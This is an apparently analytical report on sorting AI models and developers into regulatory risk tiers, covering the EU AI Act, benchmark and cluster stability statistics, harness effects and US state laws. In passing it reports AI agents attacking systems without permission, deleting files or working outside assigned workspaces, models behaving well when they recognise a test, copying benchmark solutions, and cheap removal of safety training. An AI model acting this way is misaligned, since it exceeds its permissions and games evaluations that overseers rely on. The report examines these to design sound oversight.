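Reach is the only criterion in the list with a figure. The Act presumes a high impact on the market when a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Meeting that figure settles one criterion, but the Commission still has to weigh it with the others. A provider with 12,000 such users and a model below the compute threshold therefore can't be sure how the model will be classified.

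Judgement can account for unusual models. A small model trained on biological sequences might have few users and do badly on general benchmarks, yet be able to help design a pathogen. The Commission could designate it, whereas it would score too low on most weighted averages to be designated. Publishing the reasons for each designation would make later decisions easier to predict without fixing a formula.

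The Commission could still use a formula for the benchmarks alone. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to reduce a diverse set of benchmarks to a simpler capability measure by principal component analysis. In effect, this is a weighted average whose weights come from how scores vary across models. It is a reasonable way to find the most advanced models, but the weights don't reflect danger. An ability that varies independently of the others may get very little weight even if it is the one that makes a model dangerous.

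### Popular models

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A single slanted answer about climate policy does little harm, but the same slant in millions of conversations could change public opinion, even if the model is far from the frontier of capability. They expect these harms to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but think they are almost certainly happening already.

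For harms that grow with the number of users, multiplying the risk per user by reach makes more sense than averaging reach with other scores. If a biased answer changes the mind of one user in 10,000, a model with 50 million users changes 5,000 minds and one with 500,000 users changes 50. An average would raise a popular model's score even if the model had no bias. Reach is a weaker indicator of the risk of a biological attack, for which one competent user may be enough.

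Röttger and colleagues propose that the companies hosting a model report its number of users every month. The companies would count registered users who send more than a set number of requests, internet addresses where users don't need to register, and customers who connect their own software to the model. Such a customer might run an app with a million users, so it would report its own user count as well. Some people would then be counted twice in the total.

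Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and online mentions as measures because neither shows how many people are using a model now. Surveys are little better, since most people don't know which version they are using. The researchers do not set a threshold, though they expect the relevant user numbers to be in the millions. A model's popularity, unlike its training compute, can change, so its status could change too.

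The EU AI Act is unclear about whether a weak but popular model can count as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 treats either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to reach as enough. However, the definition in Article 3 limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues think the Act allows reach to be considered, and they propose it as one of several criteria.

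They also acknowledge that adding popular models could dilute the Act's focus on dangerous capabilities, stretch the regulator's staff and cause political disputes over what counts as bias. Some duties also would not fit these models, since protecting a chatbot's parameters from theft does nothing about its political slant. A separate duty to test widely used models for bias would address the harm more directly than putting them in the same tier as models that can break into hardened systems.

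### Whether propensity should count

The argument against counting propensity is that it can change while a model's capabilities stay the same. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Behaviour also depends on the setting. In Emmerson and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score fell from 69.0 on reworded requests to 51.5 in simulated deployments, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 86.7 to 93.2. A good result in one setting is therefore weak grounds for lowering a model's tier in all settings.

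In several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked systems they had no permission to enter. Capability scores alone do not describe such conduct. If two models are equally good at hacking, the one that starts attacks without being asked is more dangerous. Vanschoren similarly argues that safety benchmarks can show harmful behaviour directly, while a capability score only suggests that harm is possible.

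Both arguments can be right, because the first is about whether good behaviour should lower a tier and the second gives a reason for bad behaviour to raise one. A regulator could set the tier by capability and move a model up if it seriously misbehaves in a realistic test, but never move it down for behaving well. A model that recognised the test and behaved well would then stay in the tier set by its capabilities.

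One objection is that developers would get no credit for making well-behaved models. Relaxing some conditions within the tier, as Toh and Jain's approach to access suggests, would partly answer this. Developers would also have a reason to avoid finding misbehaviour, so someone else should run at least some of the tests.

Very weak models need an exception, because their help with a weapon may be useless. Misbehaviour should raise the tier only when the model is capable enough to do serious harm, and here it does make sense to require two triggers:

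| Tier by capability | Serious misbehaviour | Final tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Low |
| Middle | No | Middle |
| Middle | Yes | High |
| High | No | High |

Emmerson and colleagues combine behaviour and capability differently. Their dashboard calculates

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

where *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability index and *w* is a weight that the user chooses. With *w* at 0.5, a capable, well-behaved model with *s* = 90 and *c* = 60 scores 60. A very weak, badly behaved model with *s* = 10 and *c* = 5 scores about 31, so it looks much less safe although it can do very little. This is a geometric mean of safety scores, which one bad result can drag down. A geometric mean of the corresponding risks would give about 24 for the capable model and 21 for the weak one, which seems closer to the truth.

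The regulator also has to decide how often a model must misbehave before its tier changes. A model that attacks an outside system in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without an attack. A company that ran the model 10,000 times a day would see about ten attacks daily.

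## Checking whether a grouping is stable and tracks risk

Before a regulator attaches duties to tiers or clusters, it should check whether the grouping is stable, meaning that the same models would end up together if somebody repeated the work with other questions, settings or methods. The grouping also has to be valid, which here means that models in different groups differ in the harm they could do. It makes sense to check stability first, because that takes less work and a grouping that changes with every rerun can't track risk.

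### Measuring agreement between two groupings

Each rerun produces a new grouping, and the tester needs to measure how well it matches the original. The simplest measure is the Rand index, the share of model pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It usually overstates the match because, with several groups, any grouping separates most pairs, so even two random groupings agree on many of them. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this chance agreement.

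Suppose a tester groups six models as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, and a rerun gives {1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6}. Only model 5 has moved. Of the 15 possible pairs, the original grouping puts 3 together and the rerun puts 4 together, and 2 pairs are together in both. If the groups kept their sizes but the models fell into them at random, we would expect 3 × 4 / 15 = 0.8 pairs to be together in both. The formula is

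ARI = (pairs together in both − expected) / (average of the two counts − expected)

which here gives

(2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) ≈ 0.44

The unadjusted Rand index is 12/15, or 0.80. An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means the groupings are identical, 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than expected by chance.

Intermediate values of the adjusted Rand index (ARI) are hard to interpret, as Warrens and van der Hoef (2022) point out in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*. They also show that large groups dominate the result, because the number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size. In their biological example, an algorithm sorted 336 proteins from eight known classes. Their counts give an ARI of 0.73, although the algorithm put 34 of the 35 proteins in one class into the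 same group as most of a larger class.

This is a serious weakness for risk tiers, where the top group is usually the smallest. If 40 models form groups of 20, 17 and 3, and a rerun merges the two smaller groups, the ARI is still an excellent-looking 0.87, even though the most dangerous models have lost their separate tier. The ARI also ignores the order of the tiers, so moving a model from the lowest tier to the highest counts no more than moving it to the middle one. Testers should therefore always publish the ARI with a list of the models that changed tier.

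### Resampling the test items

The easiest check reuses the answers the models have already given. The tester draws items at random from the original test, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new test is as long as the original. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recalculates the scores, groups the models again and repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times.

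Models near a line will often move. Suppose two models score 55 and 61, each with a standard error of 3. The standard error of the difference is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

If the true gap were 6 points, the models would swap order in about 8% of repeats. But the tester knows only the measured gap, which may be too large or too small because of random error. If we account for that error and assume every true gap was equally plausible before the test, the chance of a swap roughly doubles to 16%.

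Tier assignments are less stable than the ranking. If the tier boundary is at 58 and two models have true scores of 55 and 61, each has a 16% chance of landing on the wrong side when the evaluation is repeated, and the chance that at least one does is 29%.

Another way to measure stability is to leave out a different part of the data each time, regroup, and average the ARI between each new grouping and the original. The genetics paper *Spatial clustering of array CGH features in combination with hierarchical multiple testing* (2010) does this. If a tester left out a tenth of the prompts each time, each new grouping would still use 90% of the original prompts, so the average would overstate how well the grouping would hold up on an entirely new test.

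If the prompts come in batches by subject and the tester wants to draw conclusions about other subjects too, the tester has to resample whole batches rather than individual prompts, whichever version it uses.

### A safety test that separated no two of 20 models

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial models in ten areas, including misinformation, self-harm and impersonation. His company's software, Aymara AI, generated 25 prompts for each area and marked the responses as safe or unsafe. He dropped 24 of the 250 prompts because the marking was inconsistent.

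Mean scores ran from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Across all 20 models, the scores varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.04). Contreras then compared all 190 pairs of models. At the usual 5% level, we would expect nine or ten false positives even if all the models were equally safe. After he corrected for this, no pair differed significantly.

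The test had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, so its result doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Contreras used ten scores per model, one for each area, and these typically varied by about 25 points around the model's average. With that much variation and so few areas, two averages had to differ by about 41 points to pass the corrected test, and the largest gap was 34. Contreras attributes the lack of significant differences to the small number of areas and expects a larger test to find some. That is plausible, but his data don't establish which models would differ.

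Part of the problem lies in the analysis. Much of the variation arose because some areas were hard for every model. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Since all the models answered the same prompts, a tester can compare them area by area and remove the shared difficulty. Contreras's published averages and spreads are enough for a rough recalculation:

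| What the analysis treats as chance variation | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|
| All variation between areas | 41 points |
| Variation between areas, after removing shared difficulty | 21 points |
| Only the choice of prompts within these ten areas | 12 points |

When the required gap is 21 points, each of the six highest-scoring models differs significantly from each of the three lowest. The 12-point figure suits only claims about these ten areas, but regulators usually want to know about safety more widely.

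Even the 12-point figure would not justify a line between the sixth and seventh models, which scored 83.1% and 78.8%. A regulator could put the top six and the bottom three in different groups and leave the other 11 unassigned until it had better data. But it should first check whether the score measures the right thing. The score counts reciting copyrighted text as much as helping with illegal activities, so it would be a poor measure of serious harm even if it were perfectly precise.

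### Changing the prompts and the set-up

The next check needs new answers, which the tester collects by rewording the prompts, asking each question several times and varying settings such as the reasoning effort. Asking once can be misleading because models often answer the same prompt differently. Qiao and colleagues collected one response per prompt from each of their 32 models and acknowledge that their distances include this random variation.

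The tester should also change the harness, the software that gives a model its task and carries information from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the same day. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations.

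| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different levels of effort, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80%, Astra would be above it with the Provider Adapter and below it with the Standard harness at every level of effort that ARC Prize tried. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no effort than with low effort, so more effort didn't always help.

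The harness can also affect scores for models other than Astra. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had a threefold gain from retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations. Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness, as METR's very different time horizons for Sol showed.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the gap between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, a gap of about 92 points, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is about 55 points.

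A capability tier should be based on the higher score, because it depends on what a model can do when properly equipped. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with labels. A regulator should also publish both, labelled, and record before testing which one determines the tier.

### Dropping a model or changing the method

One stability check is whether adding or removing a model moves any other model into a different tier. A fixed threshold always passes, but clusters and thresholds set relative to the leading model can fail.

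Suppose four models score 40, 45, 60 and 65 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a regulator uses k-means to form two groups. The algorithm puts 40 with 45 and 60 with 65. If the regulator adds a very weak model that scores 5, the best solution is to put the new model in its own group and the other four together. The models that scored 40 and 45 would then join the higher group only because the regulator had added a weaker model.

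With more models, the tester can repeat the clustering many times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of theme park visitors, clustered 1,000 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the visitors. For each pair of visitors, it calculated how often they landed in the same group when both were in the subsample. If two AI models were both present in 640 runs and shared a group in 350 of them, the figure would be about 55%. On that evidence, it would be hard to defend either giving them different duties or claiming that they clearly belong together.

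The theme-park study also restarted its algorithm 300 times from random positions and compared the results using ARI. Such restarts are worth doing, but they only show whether the algorithm keeps finding the same solution for the same data.

A score for each cluster is often more useful than one for the whole grouping. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes software that finds the closest match to each original cluster in every resample. It scores each match by Jaccard similarity, the number of members in both clusters divided by the number in either. In the six-model example, {1,2} scores 1, {3,4} scores 2/3 and {5,6} scores 1/2. The tester averages each cluster's scores over many resamples, usually about 100.

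RDocumentation gives rules of thumb for the average. A stable cluster should score at least 0.75. A score between 0.6 and 0.75 may reflect a real pattern, but which members belong to it is doubtful, and a cluster below 0.6 should not be trusted. Small groups have more trouble meeting these thresholds because losing one member lowers their score more. A group of two that loses one member scores 0.5 in that resample, while a group of ten scores 0.9. *ERICA* (2026) proposes another score for each cluster, based on how consistently its members return to it. With *K* clusters, this score ranges from 1/*K* to 1.

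*Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) describes a check that the tester can use when a new generation of models arrives. The tester assigns this year's models to the groups formed from last year's, then clusters this year's models afresh and calculates the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two results. A low ARI means that last year's groups no longer describe the models on the market.

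Finally, the tester changes the method, because scaling and linkage can each regroup the same four models, as we saw earlier. Qiao and colleagues' results are more reassuring in some respects. They tried three other embedding networks, one of them 73 times smaller than the original, and the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.92 or 0.93. With these networks, between 19 and 22 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family, compared with 21 originally. When they compared responses word piece by word piece, 28 models kept the same nearest neighbour. But with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, only 14 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family. The broad pattern is stable, but a duty that depended on a model's nearest neighbour could change with the distance measure.

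### Comparing the groups with an outside outcome

A grouping that passes all these checks still needs to predict an outcome that was not used to form it. The best outcomes to test against are close to actual harm, such as reported incidents, successful attacks by expert testers, or how much a model helps novices in laboratory studies.

In *AcademiClaw*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 80 difficult tasks from university students and found that the models had different styles of work. Claude Opus 4.6 spent much of its effort reading files first, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly ran commands, and GPT-5.4 used few tools of any kind. The researchers also audited each run for unsafe actions, such as deleting files without permission or looking outside the assigned workspace.

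| Model | Share of tool calls that ran commands | Overall safety | Staying within the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.8% | 87.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.9% | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.2% | 80.8 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 65.9% | 86.5 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.3% | 74.9 | 31.6 |

Gemini ran the most commands and had the lowest safety score. Lu and colleagues cautiously suggest that its trial-and-error style led it to break more rules. But MiniMax also leaned towards running commands and scored nearly as well as the Claude models, while Qwen had a balanced style and was almost as bad as Gemini at staying within the workspace. Across the six models, the correlation between the share of commands and overall safety is −0.62, but without Gemini it is −0.04, so a regulator that assigned risk tiers by working style would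 have been relying on one model's results.

Even this comparison is not fully independent, because the safety audit examined the same tool calls used to identify the styles. Gemini ran 42 commands per task and GPT-5.4 ran eight, so Gemini had more chances to break a rule. Using separate runs for the styles and the audit would make a better test, and more than one attempt per task would also help.

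Six models are also too few for this check to be convincing. Even if the three most harmful models all fell into a higher-risk group of three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are only 20 ways to choose three models from six. With 12 models in two groups of six, an equally perfect split would happen by chance one time in 924.

With enough models, the tester can leave out one at a time and predict its harm from the average harm of the others in its group. If this works no better than predicting from the average of all the models, the groups add no information about risk.

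### How a stable grouping can mislead

Stable errors are a particular problem because every rerun seems to confirm them. Qiao and colleagues' model families persist under several measures, for instance, but a company's name is a poor guide to danger when the company sells both tiny models and its most capable one. The tester can check whether models that a grouping separates within a family, such as two Claude models, also differ in the harm they could do. If the grouping only separates one company's models from another's, it adds no information beyond the company's name.

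Response style can produce equally stable groups. One way to detect this is to have a separate model summarise in one plain sentence the help each response gave, then regroup the models by those summaries. If the original groups disappear, they probably reflected length, tone or formatting.

The tester should also translate a sample of the prompts into other languages and see which models change groups. Contreras tested only in English and warns that models may behave differently in other languages. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Hindi would be in the safe group every time the tester resampled English prompts.

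Faulty tests can also give consistent results. SWE-bench Pro measures whether models can make changes to real software, and the best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the full set), while human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Both groups reviewed only the flagged tasks, so they could have missed other broken ones.

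Some hidden tests reject correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete solutions, so a model can look weaker or stronger than it is. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks passes 587. If 219 of the tasks are broken, its score on the 512 sound ones could be anywhere from 72% (if it passed every broken task and 368 sound ones) to 100% (if it passed every sound task and 75 broken ones).

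The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it includes tasks that are too easy to pass, so the results may not conflict. Resampling would not have revealed either problem, because each new sample would contain about the same share of broken tasks.

Developers can also train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. By then the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of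 popular AI coding test is broken*.

Training a model to pass a safety test is more worrying than training it to pass a coding test. A model that has learned to refuse 200 known prompts can look safe when tested on them and still help anyone who rephrases the request. Memorised answers on a capability test make a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution.

### Results that should stop the tiers from being used

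The tester should decide in advance what would count as failure, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result after months of work. These limits are a reasonable starting point, though the right figures depend on what the tiers trigger:

| Check | Stop using the tiers if |
|---|---|
| Resample the test items | More than one model in ten changes tier in a typical rerun |
| Change prompts and settings | A realistic set-up moves a model up, and nobody can justify ignoring that set-up |
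| Drop or add a model | One weak or unusual model changes the tiers of several others |
| Change the method | Duties depend on a choice of algorithm or distance that has nothing to do with risk |
| Compare with an outside outcome | The lower tier contains models as harmful as typical members of the higher one |

The comparison with an outside outcome should count most. If only a few borderline models change tier, the regulator can put them in the higher tier and keep the rest of the scheme. But if the grouping has no relation to harm, moving a few models won't fix it.

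If the regulator stops using a grouping, it should keep safeguards in place while it looks for a better method. Existing models can keep their current duties, and new models can take on those of the higher tier. The regulator may still use an unstable grouping to help choose which models to test next, but should not use it to exempt a model from testing.

### Error bars, buffer zones and retesting

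A published tier should come with a measure of how certain it is. Assuming a flat prior, if the line between tiers is at 58 and the standard error is 3, a model that scores 61 has about an 84% chance of truly being above the line, and one that scores 55 has about a 16% chance. Publishing these percentages shows that both models are borderline, which the labels "high" and "low" would hide.

A buffer zone puts the more doubtful of these models in the higher tier too. To catch 95% of models whose true score is exactly at the line, the regulator needs a buffer of about 1.65 standard errors below it, or 5 points here. Any model that scored 53 or more would enter the higher tier, including both models in the example, but a model with a true score of 50 would have a 16% chance of entering.

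The buffer also has to cover improvement between tests. If better tools and prompting raise a model's score by about a point a month and the regulator retests every six months, the buffer should grow by 6 points, to 11. The model would then enter the higher tier at 47. Testing every three months would reduce the buffer to 8 points, so some harmless models would stay out of the higher tier.

Models at the edge of the buffer could still move back and forth between tiers. If the entry line is 53, a model with a true score of 53 has an even chance of scoring above or below it on each test. The regulator can reduce this movement by setting a lower exit line. If a model leaves the higher tier only when it scores below 48, the same model has about a 5% chance of leaving at each retest.

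A lower exit line makes repeated testing a problem, because each test gives a harmless model another chance to enter by mistake. A model with a true score of 50 and a 16% chance of entering on each test has about a 50% chance of entering at least once in four tests. The regulator should therefore average the results as long as neither the model nor the set-up has changed. The average of four tests has a standard error of 1.5 and would exceed 53 only about 2% of the time.

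A buffer of a few points does not protect against the errors described earlier. The choice of harness moved Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, and a buffer that wide would put nearly every model in the higher tier. The regulator has to correct the set-up or test with several harnesses, and repair or replace any faulty test items.

Held-out tests make training to the test harder because developers have not seen the questions. Contreras kept most of his prompts private for this reason. If a model scores 90% on 200 public questions and 70% on 200 equally difficult private ones, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The tester should use other models to confirm that the two sets are equally difficult.

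Private questions don't stay private forever, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends every question to the developer. Contracts can forbid the developer to train on them, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it complied. It is safer to replace some of the questions each round and keep a few old ones so that results can be compared between rounds.

Each time a regulator retests the models, it should also check the tests by examining a sample of items, including some that no model solves and some that every model solves. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a regulator that reviewed its tests only once a year could have kept using it for many more months.

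## Sorting developers instead of models

A developer may release new versions of a model a month apart, but a company is easier to identify than a model and changes more slowly. California, New York and Illinois have therefore passed laws that sort developers into two tiers, although the laws still use training compute to decide which developers to include.

### The case for regulating companies

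Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, with a smaller role for rules on particular models and uses. Ball worked on the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

Some dangers come from how a company is run rather than from the properties of any model, so testing its models would not reveal them. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state steals it and builds its own models. It might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

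Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might belong in a low tier for biological risk, but together they could be a serious threat. A system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel is not necessarily safer than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train.

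A law that applies to companies also doesn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they are training, storing or running. Between reports, developers would disclose any decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether they called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

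One argument for sorting developers is that they resemble banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. The comparison works well for a chatbot that its developer runs and updates every day, but less well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer's later conduct has little effect on the copies.

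Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to this year. They think legislators can follow changes in companies and their spending more easily than changes in models. But a large software company would have to decide how much of its engineering budget counts as AI research, much as developers now have to decide which computation counts as training.

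### Small companies and harmless models

A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. They also count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one of them would be fairly obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that a small company could build a dangerous model. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a capability that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost between about $45 million and $230 million in three years, even if chips didn't get any cheaper. If that capability could help someone make a biological weapon, many companies below the spending threshold would be able to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend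 investing heavily in society's defences, and argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules because their models would pose additional risks.

Large companies also build many harmless models, and running a full set of misuse tests on every translation tool would waste time. This is a good reason to sort models for testing, but it doesn't count against company-wide duties such as staff vetting, which needs only one procedure however many models a company has.

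Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid law as a possible intermediate step. It would apply to any company that had trained at least one model above a compute threshold, but would regulate the company's conduct more widely. The three state laws largely take this form, with a revenue test for the stricter duties.

### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

California first tried a law based mainly on models. The bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill's successor, SB 53, as much narrower and focused on transparency.

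California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tests:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of its affiliates.

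New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two tests. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, also has these tests. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

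All three texts divide the main duties in the same way:

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
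| Send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |

The duty to report on internal use partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about unreleased models. But the frameworks and reports need only cover frontier models. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's biology example, the weaker model could fall outside the rules if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if the same company owned both models. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not require it.

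The states differ more on deadlines and supervision:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers file a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large developers need an independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

All three require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

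In New York, a large developer must renew its disclosure statement at least every two years, name its main owners and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The state must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which would show outsiders which companies are in the higher tier, except any that wrongly failed to file.

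Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it. The advocacy group ARI argues more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

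The federal government may also regulate by company. According to a Lawfare article, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The article proposes a design in which the organisation's rules would legally bind all frontier developers.

### A company above the compute line and below the revenue line

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens in 2027, and plans to offer it in all three states. By the usual formula, the training compute is

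6 × (500 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The start-up had $300 million in revenue in 2026 and has no affiliates, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $170 million, which the start-up could raise from investors.

A smaller developer must publish the basic facts about its model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. California also forbids it from punishing employees who manage these risks for reporting a serious danger. The developer does not have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, file a disclosure statement or hire an auditor, even if its model is as capable as those of the largest companies.

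Even the duties it does have are weakly enforced. The main penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers. If the start-up reported an incident six weeks late, it would have broken the law, but these clauses would not allow the state to fine it. (In California, an employee who successfully sued the start-up for retaliation could still recover legal fees.)

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft, a technology distributor, gives the same figures for Illinois. For a company with enough revenue to be in the higher tier, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover.

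The start-up's tier can change even if its model stays the same. If its revenue rises to $800 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2028. If a company with $20 billion in revenue buys control of it, its tier seems to change immediately, because the test includes affiliates' revenue from the previous year. An investor that doesn't control the start-up is not an affiliate, however much money it provides.

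Revenue is a poor measure of how much a young company can spend on AI. A start-up that raised $3 billion and spent $1.5 billion on research before selling anything would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold but remain in the lower tier in all three states. An established company with $50 billion in revenue would fall outside both tiers if its largest model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, although that model would be well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

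Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model also seems to fall outside both tiers. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that used 10^20 operations to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model would fall far short of the threshold, although the resulting model could be more dangerous than the original.

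In the law's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance which tier they will be in, and whether outsiders can check.

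Adding a spending test as an alternative to the revenue test would cover well-funded start-ups. It would still miss people who remove a model's safeguards. Only a rule about the modified model can cover them.

### What ratings of companies measure

The state laws rely heavily on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

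They also calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would get 54%:

| Area | Median company | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can most easily borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The problem is different in risk analysis, where even the imaginary company gets only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, so an auditor would struggle to establish that a company had broken its promise.

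These scores measure whether commitments appear in a document, not how good the commitments are or whether the company keeps them, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could double its score by rewriting its framework without changing anything else, and a careful company that wrote little down would score badly.

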